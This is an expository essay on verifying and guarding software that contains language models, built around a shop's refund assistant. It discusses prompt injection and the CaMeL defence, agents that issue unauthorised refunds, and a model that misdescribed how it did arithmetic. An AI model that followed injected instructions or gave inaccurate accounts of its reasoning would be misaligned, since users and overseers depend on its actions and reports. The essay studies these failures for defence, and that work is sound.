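Programmers routinely rely on components they don't understand. The shop might use a compiled library, a file of machine instructions, to shrink the photographs that customers attach to their complaints. No one at the shop has read the library's source code, and the programmer who chose it knows only that it makes large pictures smaller. She has a functional understanding of the library, as she does of the model.

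But the library's author wrote each part for a reason and can often explain it, and somebody can read the source code even if the shop never does. Creel leaves out this sort of opacity, because it comes from withheld information or a lack of expertise, and analyses systems that remain opaque to the skilled people who create them. The engineers who trained a language model have its weights, data and training code, but they still cannot state its rule for recognising damage.

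A library also usually has a specification, at least in its documentation. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit. "Returns an image of the requested width and height" is explicit, and anyone can check it for any picture. A language model comes instead with benchmark scores and advice on how to use it. If the model refunds a worn-out jacket, the refund doesn't contradict anything in the model's documentation.

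Documentation doesn't prevent every misunderstanding. Creel describes Python integration functions that accept kinds of data the programmer didn't have in mind and return a different number from the one she wanted, without any error message. But the programmer can look up what the functions do or write her own.

### The argument from finite tests

Some people argue that nobody can verify a model from its behaviour alone, where "verify" means establishing that it will behave correctly on every input it may receive. They reason that tests cover only finitely many of the possible inputs, so a tester who wants to conclude anything about the rest has to assume something about the model's structure or about which inputs will arrive. For learned models, they say, the evidence for either assumption is weak.

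The premise about finite tests is hard to dispute for any system that takes text as input. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible sequences of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Testing can still verify a component with very few possible inputs. A small network that takes four yes-or-no answers has 16 possible inputs, and the shop could try them all.

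A few tests can reveal a lot about ordinary code because programmers know its structure. Suppose the shop tests its approval rule with refunds of $50, $199, $201 and $500, and all four are routed correctly. A program that paid out every refund of exactly $613 without approval would pass the same tests. A programmer who reads the line `if refund > 200` can rule that out, because the line contains no other condition.

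Engineers who build physical things can often rely on continuity. A bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will hold a 39-tonne one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that programs lack this property. Their failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so a program that works under heavy load may still fail under a light one.

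Neural networks are more continuous than most programs, in that a small change in the input numbers usually causes a small change in the output numbers. But customers write in words, and one word can rightly reverse a decision. A customer who writes "The kettle was cracked when it arrived" should get a refund, but adding "not" before "cracked" removes the reason for one. A correct answer to one version of the complaint therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the other.

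Models often handle new complaints well, even ones worded in ways no programmer would have anticipated, and a good score on unseen examples is still real evidence that they will continue to do so. But this evidence is statistical, and it depends on the assumption that future complaints will resemble the tested ones.

### Large programs that nobody fully understands

One objection to treating learned models as a special case is that large hand-written systems are opaque too. Creel's examples include climate models, which scientists assemble over many years from separate models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation. To make the parts work together, programmers add kludges, local fixes with no basis in theory. After enough of these, nobody can say exactly which algorithm the whole program follows.

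Errors in well-known scientific software can also go unnoticed for a long time. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation with two standard packages, CLASS and CAMB, and by comparing the results found coding errors that their colleagues had not known about.

The objection is correct about whole systems. Littlewood and Strigini made the argument from finite tests about conventional software, and it applies to a million-line program as much as to a model if the only evidence for the program is that it has worked so far.

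With code, though, people can look for other evidence, one part at a time. The cosmologists could trace a disagreement between two numbers to the mistakes that caused it, and correct them. A programmer can read the refund assistant's approval rule without understanding the code that draws the web page, and for some code, programmers can even prove that a property always holds. A language model's weights don't divide into parts like these, and no group of them is known to contain only the rule about damaged goods.

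### How many trials a low failure rate requires

A tester who can't inspect a component's structure may still have good reason to believe that future inputs will resemble past ones. Testing can then establish a failure rate. Suppose that each complaint in a test is a random draw from the complaints the shop receives, and that the model fails on any one of them with probability p. The probability of n complaints in a row without a failure is

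(1 − p)ⁿ

If the shop wants to show with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 10,000 complaints, it has to make this probability no more than 5% for p = 0.0001:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

It therefore needs about 30,000 independent trials without a single failure. A convenient shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
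|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

The 95% describes the test, not the model. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000 or worse, a model would get through 30,000 trials without a failure at most 5% of the time. A test of 10,000 trials is too short, because a model that fails on average once in 10,000 complaints has a 37% chance of passing it. If the model fails once during the test, the shop needs about 47,400 trials in total to reach the same conclusion.

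These numbers are practical for some purposes. An employee who takes two minutes to check each proposed refund can check 30,000 in 1,000 hours. A shop that can tolerate one wrong refund in 10,000 could reasonably decide that such a test is enough, even though nobody knows how the model works. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that people can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but acknowledges that it is extremely difficult to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

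*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

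Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, examined two possible ways around this limit. One was to replace some of the testing by extrapolating from how a program normally improves as programmers remove its bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first correction and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 corrections, but it would take about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug.

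Several independently written programs could also vote on each answer. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are unrelated, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson tested whether failures are unrelated, using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Two language models might similarly both mistake a worn-out jacket for a damaged one, so the shop would again have to count trials to measure how often they go wrong together.

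Littlewood and Strigini also approached the question from the user's side. Suppose an observer starts out knowing nothing about a system's reliability and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an observer knows nothing about a system except that it has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. The exact figures depend on how one represents complete ignorance, but the general result doesn't. To be confident about a period much longer than the test, the observer needs strong grounds for confidence before the test begins, such as knowledge of the design, which people lack for a learned model.

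In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that fast computers can now simulate very long periods of use, and that this makes other doubts more important, such as whether the test's oracle is trustworthy. The oracle is whatever decides if an answer is right, which in the shop's case is an employee. If employees misjudge one complaint in 1,000, they will make about 30 mistakes in 30,000 trials, while a model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would make about three.

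They also reject the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software. A protection system for a nuclear plant may be a few lines of code, while an air-traffic-control system is vast, so people can gather very different evidence about each.

### When a clean test no longer applies

The shop's 30,000 trials are evidence about next month only if next month brings the same mix of complaints. Suppose the shop starts selling phones, 1% of complaints are now about them, and the model mishandles one in 20 of these. Phones alone then add five failures per 10,000 complaints, five times the limit the shop thought it had established. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

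People who want to cheat the shop cause a worse problem. A failure rate weights each wording by how often customers use it. If honest customers use a certain phrase once in ten million complaints, the phrase hardly affects the rate, even if the model always responds to it with an undeserved refund. Random testing would almost certainly miss the phrase, but a fraudster who finds it can use it in every message.

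Old results also become less useful when the supplier changes the model's weights, because they are evidence about a model the shop no longer uses. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about repairs to ordinary programs. A repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and they saw no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time again. A shop that receives 1,000 complaints a day would need a month to collect 30,000 new trials.

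The shop could instead trust the supplier's record. Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good models in a row, this is 6/7, or about 86%. That is a sensible reason to try the sixth model, but it gives far less confidence than the 30,000 trials did.

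The model may also respond differently to the same input from one run to the next. If the model wrongly refuses a particular customer's complaint in 1% of runs, a single test of that complaint will miss the problem 99% of the time.

The calculation still holds despite this variation if every trial uses a new complaint, because p then averages over both the complaints and the model's random choices. It can be wrong if the shop reuses a small set, for example by running 100 stored complaints 300 times each and counting 30,000 trials. Suppose the model always fails on one kind of complaint, which one customer in 1,000 writes. There is a 90% chance that none of the 100 stored complaints is of that kind, and repeating them would then never reveal the fault. The shop would report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 when the true rate was 1 in 1,000.

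Some variation remains even if the software always picks the most probable token. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The servers that run language models process several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which they add numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token.

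### Proving properties of neural networks

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs without testing them one by one. For example, suppose a single unit computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest possible value of 2x₁ − x₂ is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, so the output is between 0.5 and 1.1 for every permitted input. A verifier uses the bounds on each layer to compute bounds on the next, until it has bounds on the output of the whole network.

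The bounds tend to become too wide as they pass through the network. Suppose two units both output the same number x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two ranges separately will calculate a range from −1 to 1. Better verifiers track how quantities depend on each other. They also split the range of inputs and calculate bounds for each piece. Here, splitting at 0.5 narrows the calculated range to between −0.5 and 0.5. The verifier continues until it has proved the property for every piece, found an input that violates it, or run out of time. In a large network, the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

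An annual competition shows which problems researchers in this field are working on. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 30 sets of problems, up from the 25 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported the year before. The new sets contain 3,618 problems in total, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. Some examples give an idea of the range:

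| Network | Number of weights and constants | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor drone | 275 | The flight stays stable within a given region |
| Sentence classifier | About 4,000 | The category stays the same across a range of inputs around a sentence |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The network's output meets set conditions in specified situations |
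| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if selected pixels change slightly |

The winner was α,β-CROWN, a verifier from the University of Illinois that took part in every set. The runner-up was vibecheck, a verifier that developers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, so a language model wrote much of its code.

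Of these, the vision transformers are the most similar to language models, which use the same general architecture. The researchers made them manageable by greatly reducing the number of layers and replacing a standard operation with a simpler one. The resulting models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Llama-2-7B, a small language model by current standards, is about 90,000 times as large. VGG-16 is much bigger than the transformers but is built from simpler operations. In some of its problems, only a single pixel changes.

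Researchers applied these methods to the sentence classifier, one version of which recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the small network classifies the list. The researchers generated many rewordings of a sentence, found the smallest box that contained all their lists, and used the verifiers to try to prove that the network puts every point in the box in the same category. Such a proof covers only the small network, not the language model. If a customer words the question in a way the researchers didn't generate, its list may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

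Even a network trained to make its properties easier to prove gets more right than anyone can prove. One such network in the competition classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of the images that the answer would stay correct if each colour value changed by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding network classified 57.2% correctly, and the proven share was 35.5%. Across six networks, the verifier reached no conclusion on 2,994 of 60,000 problems within the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem.

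Verifiers can also be wrong. To catch verifiers that claim false proofs, the organisers included problems with known answers and others with hidden counterexamples. A tool received 10 points for a correct result and lost 150 for an incorrect one. Even a correct proof may not describe the running network exactly, because many verifiers assume perfect arithmetic, while real computers round numbers. Littlewood and Strigini wrote more broadly in 1993 that a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its environment, which may not match reality.

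A faster verifier would not be enough for the refund assistant, because the shop has no suitable property for it to check. A person can understand "Every complaint that describes damage leads to a refund", but stating it mathematically would require defining the set of all texts that describe damage. The shop gave the task of recognizing those texts to the model because nobody could write that definition. Most problems in the competition avoid this difficulty because the verifier checks whether a small numerical change to a known example alters the result. A few, mostly about controlling machines, cover every state the machine can be in, which is possible because engineers can define a safe state.

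### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a trained network produces its outputs. If they succeeded, testers would know enough about the network's structure to reason about untested inputs. Creel discusses a method called LIME, which takes one decision, observes how the network responds to similar inputs, and fits a simple formula to the responses. For a network that diagnoses illness, LIME might attribute a diagnosis of flu to sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue. The formula describes how the network behaves for similar patients, but it isn't what the network calculates, so it could be misleading about a patient with different symptoms.

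Researchers at Google had more success with a method that works backwards from a label. They started with random noise and repeatedly altered it to raise the network's confidence that it showed a dumbbell. The resulting pictures contained dumbbells, but also the arms of people lifting them. The researchers suspected that none of the training pictures showed a dumbbell without an arm. The results suggest that the network may do badly on a dumbbell lying on the floor. A high score on ordinary photographs would not have revealed that the network associated dumbbells with arms. As Creel notes, the researchers could not easily find the part of the network to change, and the usual remedy is to retrain it with better pictures.

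In a 2025 paper, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. They built a substitute for part of the model from units that are easier to interpret, because each tends to become active for one recognisable thing, and traced how these units influenced each other. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, units associated with Texas became active before it answered "Austin". To check that these units mattered, the researchers replaced their activity with that of units for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

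The researchers also examined how the model added 36 and 59. One group of units estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together the two groups produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

The method gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute reproduces the original model imperfectly, and it doesn't show what determines which earlier words the model uses at each point. The analysis also took people hours for prompts of a few dozen words, whereas the refund assistant's prompt contains a policy, an order record and a customer's letter.

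Each of these accounts describes what happened on one prompt. To predict the model's answers to other sums, the researchers would have to show that it uses the same two groups of units for those sums. There are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, so anyone can test the model on all of them, but the shop can't test every complaint a customer might make about a jacket.

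## What surrounding code can and cannot guarantee

The online shop can't predict how its model will respond to every complaint, but it can control what the program does with each response. Its rule that an employee must approve any refund above $200 can be an invariant, a property that code enforces regardless of the model's output. The shop can't make "every refund is deserved" an invariant, because nobody can write code to check it.

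### The $200 rule as an invariant

The $200 rule holds whatever the model replies. The code either gets a number from the reply or rejects the reply. If the number is above 200, the code sends the case to an employee and pays only after approval, so a customer who talks the model into proposing $5,000 still needs an employee to approve it. If the number is 200 or less, the rule doesn't apply. These cases cover every possible reply, including replies to complaints nobody has imagined, so the shop doesn't need thousands of trials to show that the rule holds.

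The argument does assume that every payment goes through this code. If the agent also had a tool for issuing gift cards, or could run commands on a computer that stores the payment password, money could leave the shop without reaching the rule. The customer with the $260 coffee machine might also receive two refunds of $130, neither of which is above the limit. To prevent this, the code has to add up what the shop has already refunded on the order:

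```
if refunded_so_far + refund > 200:
    send_to_employee(order, refund)
else:
    pay(order, refund)
```

The code also has to be correct, and even these four lines have a weakness. Python has a value called `nan`, for "not a number", and its standard parser for JSON, a common format for tool requests, accepts it. Python treats `nan > 200` as false, so the program would pay. If the code instead paid only when the total was at most 200, a `nan` total would go to an employee. Tests with ordinary amounts would not reveal the difference between the two versions. Larger programs have more such gaps. Of the 83 invariant clauses that Joshi wrote down, 56 had passed a test in the desktop agent, while 15 were unresolved or known to be false there.

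Programmers can sometimes replace tests with a proof. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard for agents and a proof, checked by the software Lean, that the guard allows a tool call needing approval only if it comes with an unused confirmation. An agent therefore can't use one approval for two refunds. The rules are short (a retailer's policy takes 97 lines). But this protection depends on someone having marked the right tools as needing approval.

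Finally, the approver has to read the case. Code can record that an employee pressed a button, but it can't establish that she read the complaint first. The approval step in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) also has a setting for automatic approval, under which the code would work as designed and nobody would look at the refund.

### Why code cannot check that a refund is deserved

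Nobody has defined damage in a form that code could check, so the shop might ask a second model to judge each case and have the code block any refund that model rejects. This invariant would guarantee that no rejected refund is paid, but not that the second model is right about the kettle. The complaint also lacks some of the necessary facts, so even a perfect reader might not be able to tell whether the customer cracked the kettle herself.

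Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a case very close to the shop's. They work for Skilder, which develops software for controlling agents, and ran the test on a simulation of its product. A user asked for an immediate refund of $1,200, and the right response was to pay nothing and pass the request on. When six models made ten attempts each with a refund tool that had no limit in code, they issued a refund in 54 of the 60 trials.

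With a $500 limit in code, none of the 60 trials produced a refund above $500. In nine trials, however, the model issued a $500 refund that the customer had not agreed to accept as a substitute. The agent handled the whole request correctly in 48 trials. Models with specialist instructions and no limit did so in 57 of 60, though no code would have stopped them from paying the full $1,200.

The shop can still write code for the parts of its policy that it can define exactly, such as where a refund can go. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer wants $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard, although the payment came from a gift card. A general check passes because the Mastercard is on the customer's profile. A refund-specific rule then compares the destination with the order's payment history, blocks the refund before it runs, and returns it to the model for correction.

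Surrounding code can also check the order of events. Stettler and colleagues tested a policy that allowed a refund only after the agent had opened a ticket and the customer had declined two other offers. Without a guard, models with direct access to all the tools paid too early in 9 of 30 trials. With a guard that checked the earlier steps, they never paid too early.

Translating a long policy into rules by hand is slow, so in *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model propose the rules and used conventional code to check and enforce them. The share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on simulated airline bookings and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a retailer. These percentages count only violations of clauses that someone had put into checkable form.

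The proposed rules were often unusable. Yu and colleagues' checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones for structural defects. One rule required the customer to log in before the agent used any tool, including the tools for logging in, so the agent could never have used any of them. In another case, a telephone company instructed its staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. An employee would have noticed the absurdity, but code applies such a rule every time. In recorded conversations that had ended well, this rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

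### Runtime assurance: a simple controller that can take over

Code can't pause a car at motorway speed until a person is free to help, as it can with a doubtful refund. Engineers therefore add a second controller that can take over from the first, a method called runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system without any guarantee of safety. A simple safe controller serves as a backup, and a monitor selects which of the two is in control.

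Suppose a neural network drives a car at a steady 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the safe controller only brakes. On a dry road, the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, so it needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. The brakes take half a second to respond, which adds 15 metres.

Ten times a second, the monitor checks whether the car could still stop if it followed the network for another tenth of a second, or 3 metres. It therefore requires 75 + 15 + 3 = 93 metres of clear road. If a stationary lorry is 95 metres ahead, the network keeps control. A tenth of a second later the lorry is 92 metres away, so the monitor switches to the brakes, and the car stops with 2 metres to spare.

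This works for any network, because the car starts in a position from which it can stop and the monitor never lets the network take it into one from which it can't. We can establish this without understanding or testing the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as restricting the learned controller's authority rather than making the controller fully verifiable.

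The guarantee depends on the figures. On a wet road where the brakes are half as strong, the car needs 165 metres to stop, so 93 metres is far too short. The guarantee also depends on detecting the lorry. If a second neural network finds obstacles in camera images and misses the lorry, the monitor will calculate that the road is clear. The code therefore guarantees only that the car can stop for obstacles the network has detected. Braking must also be safe, and it may not be if another lorry is close behind.

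Aircraft need a different emergency action, because they can't stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safe controller carries out a predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards.

In the original design, engineers have to verify the safe controller in advance, and once it takes over it stays in control. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the neural network and to retrain it while the system runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) introduced checks on the safe controller's commands during operation, so engineers no longer have to verify that controller in advance. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks provably kept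 groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, despite occasionally giving unsafe commands.

The refund assistant's safe action is simple, since it can send the case to an employee. The monitor is harder to build, because distance and speed can be measured, but the shop has no formula for how close a refund is to being undeserved. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) adapts Simplex to agents that change cloud computing systems. Its code similarly enforces a strict procedure for admitting a change, but the judgement of what the change means remains probabilistic.

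### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

Agents that read other people's text are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in a complaint or a web page and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Learned filters for malicious text have failed against attackers who adapt to them, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) conclude in *The LLMbda Calculus* that inspecting the content guarantees nothing. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, instead limits the effects of such text, whether or not it is detected.

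Willison (2025) describes the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. It uses two models, an idea he had proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but can't use any tools.

Suppose an employee types "Send a return label to the address in the latest complaint." The privileged model might write:

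```
complaint = get_latest_complaint()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the email address", complaint)
send_email(to=address, attachment="return_label.pdf")
```

CaMeL runs this program in its own interpreter, conventional code that executes a restricted form of Python. The first line fetches the complaint, and the interpreter tags it as coming from outside. The second line gives the complaint to the quarantined model, which returns an address. Because the address came from the complaint, the interpreter tags it as untrusted too.

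Before the third line runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The shop might allow emails to any address in its customer records and require an employee's approval for any other address. With two models but no tags or policies, the program would send the label to whatever address the quarantined model returned.

Injected text can still change the value of `address`, since the quarantined model reads the complaint and may be misled. It can't add a fourth line that emails the shop's customer list to a stranger, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the complaint. As with the $200 rule, this guarantee holds whatever the quarantined model outputs.

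Somebody has to write and update the policies, and the interpreter has to track the data without mistakes. Garby and colleagues found errors in CaMeL's tracking and built their own interpreter with machine-checked proofs. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found that the guarantee doesn't carry over to systems in which several CaMeL agents call one another, and designed an extension for that case.

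The tags record where data came from, not whether it is true. If an employee tells the assistant to pay the amount on an attached invoice, the interpreter can verify that the amount came from the invoice, but not that the amount is correct. Garby and colleagues consider such cases outside the scope of this kind of defence.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

In AgentDojo, a standard test for these defences, agents do ordinary office, banking and travel tasks, with and without injected text. According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that an agent using it completed 77% of tasks in their main configuration, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. The drop in completion rate ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across the six models in their main evaluation.

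Later tests by other researchers found greater drawbacks. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times with each of two models. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of an adapted version of CaMeL on all 97 ordinary tasks, and *AgentSys* (2026) reports a run with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model.

| Test | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's developers | 77% | 84% without a defence |
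| Garby and colleagues | 37.5% with either model | 66.7% and 70.8% with CaMeL's policies switched off |
| *SecureClaw* | 29.9% | 60.8% with SecureClaw's own defence |
| *AgentSys* | 30.0% | More than twice as many without a defence |

The last three tests come from researchers with rival designs, who did not always run CaMeL in its original form. Garby and colleagues' figures also rest on only 16 different tasks. But CaMeL's protection was excellent in all three tests. In the *SecureClaw* run, for example, none of 629 attacks succeeded.

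Better models can reduce part of this loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extension of CaMeL lost fewer tasks with more capable models, which presumably write better programs. However, they ran these tests without any policies. Some tasks require what a policy forbids, so no model can complete them under that policy. If a customer asks the shop to write to an address that isn't in its records, a strict policy will block the email however good the program is.

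Garby and colleagues built an agent that lets the program declare in advance which outside data it will trust. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 runs with injected text went wrong, and in both the agent had been told to follow a document's payment instructions.

### Reliability over 50 steps

Most of these rules apply to a single action, but a long task may need dozens. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that 50 steps all succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%.

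Now suppose that a checker examines every step and catches a share c of the errors, and that the agent corrects every error the checker catches. An error then gets through a step with probability 0.01 × (1 − c), and the whole task succeeds with probability

(1 − 0.01 × (1 − c))⁵⁰

| Checker | Errors that get through, per step | 50-step tasks without an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 60.5% |
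| Catches 50% of errors | 1 in 200 | 77.8% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 1 in 1,000 | 95.1% |

A checker that does well on one kind of error may do much worse on another. Suppose half of the refund model's errors are slips, such as copying the wrong order number, and half are misunderstandings, such as mistaking wear for damage. A second copy of the model might catch 90% of the slips but, because it interprets the policy the same way, only 10% of the misunderstandings, which is 50% of errors overall.

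Adding another copy of the checker raises the success rate only from 78% to 81%, since the copy also misses most of the misunderstandings. If two checkers each catch 90% of all errors and their misses are unrelated, only one error in 100 gets past both, and 99.5% of tasks succeed.

Sumit Gundawar, who builds software for a British clinic, tries to avoid shared weaknesses in two ways. In Talk Python's *Trustworthy AI in Healthcare and Longevity* (2026), he describes a fixed check that rejects any dose in a model's answer that doesn't appear in the source documents. He also had Claude Opus 4.7 review a platform he had built with GPT-5.5, and it caught many mistakes that GPT-5.5 had missed. He gives no measurements, and models from different companies may still make some of the same mistakes. The dose check avoids this problem because it doesn't use a model, but it only works because code can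 look up a dose.

Errors at different steps may also be related. Suppose all the errors occur in one task out of ten, where each step fails 10% of the time. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but about 90% of tasks now succeed instead of 60.5%. Cuadron and Gupta's programming agents completed 95% of single requests and 51% of chains of 20. If their errors had been independent, they would have completed 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the chains. The comparison is rough because the 95% and 51% are averages over ten models.

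Agents also don't correct every error that a checker catches. In the test where refunds had to follow two other offers, the guard blocked an early refund in 20 trials across two set-ups. The blocked refunds did no damage, but the agent later completed a valid refund in only 14 of those trials. If agents correct only 70% of the errors caught by the checker that catches 90% of them, the success rate over 50 steps falls from 95% to 83%.

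### The cost of false alarms

A checker may also flag correct steps. If it wrongly flags 2% of them, a 50-step task produces about one false alarm on average, compared with 0.45 real errors caught by the 90% checker, so more than two-thirds of the alarms are false. An employee who has to investigate them all may start dismissing them out of habit, and the CaMeL paper warns that users can tire of approval requests in the same way.

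If the code stopped a task whenever the checker raised an alarm, only 22% of tasks would finish correctly, compared with 60.5% without a checker. But only about 1% would finish with an undetected error, instead of 39.5%. That may be a good trade for bank transfers, but it would be a very bad one for sorting photographs.

Yu and colleagues measured this trade-off on AgentDojo's banking tasks. One of their rules allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. In these tests, the code refused every payment to the attacker's account, whereas 46.5% of attacks had succeeded without it. It also refused a legitimate payment because the account number appeared only on the bill. The agent completed 70.8% of ordinary tasks with the code, down from 79.2% without it, though with 16 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

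Checks in conventional code are faster than checks by a language model. With 32 agents running at once, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured a median delay of 0.72 milliseconds per request. When Yu and colleagues had a language model check each change, their simulated conversations took 74% longer.

### How companies check the agents they use

In practice, companies often keep the number of steps small. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of 60 agents in production or pilot use, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, ten steps all succeed 90.4% of the time and five 95.1%. Running five steps before a person intervenes is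 therefore about as reliable as running a 50-step task with the 90% checker.

Many teams also restrict what the agent can do. Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used structured workflows. One agent, which prepares requests for insurance approval, always looks up the coverage, reviews the medical need and identifies risks, in that order. The model does the work within each stage but can't change the stages. Another agent investigates software failures and writes reports for engineers. It has no permission to change the systems it examines, which is also an invariant and is simple to enforce.

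Pan and colleagues also asked how people check the agents' outputs. Among 31 respondents, who could give several answers, 74% used human review, 52% used a model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. With so few respondents, each percentage has a standard error of 8 or 9 points, so model judges may not be more common than fixed rules.

All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. On some teams, the judge gave each output a confidence score, and the team sent experts the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample matters because a judge that makes the same mistake as the agent may give the wrong output a high score.

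These figures come from a limited sample. Many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks, the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and about half the agents served a company's own employees. Pan and colleagues don't present their percentages as lasting estimates, because the field is changing quickly.

They suggest that rules were less common because customer support, personnel work and legal compliance need expertise that simple checks can't capture. Programming is an exception, since a team can compile the code and run its tests within minutes. A mistake by an agent that handles insurance may go unnoticed until a patient's approval is late or the company loses money.

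## Finding the cause of a failure

When a bad refund gets past the online shop's checks, someone has to find out why. In conventional code, a programmer reproduces the failure, isolates the faulty part, reads it, fixes it and adds a regression test that fails if the bug returns.

Suppose customers who paid $19.99 get only $19.98 back. A programmer runs the refund code with 19.99 and sees the missing cent every time. She runs smaller pieces of the code separately until she finds the error in the conversion from dollars to cents, `int(price * 100)`. Python calculates 19.99 × 100 as 1998.9999999999998, and `int` drops everything after the decimal point. She replaces `int` with `round` and adds a test that converts 19.99 and expects 1,999.

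### Debugging a program that contains a model

The programmer can still follow some form of these steps when the program contains a model, but reading helps much less. She may find an obvious mistake in the code or the prompt, but she can't find the reason for a bad refund by reading the model's weights.

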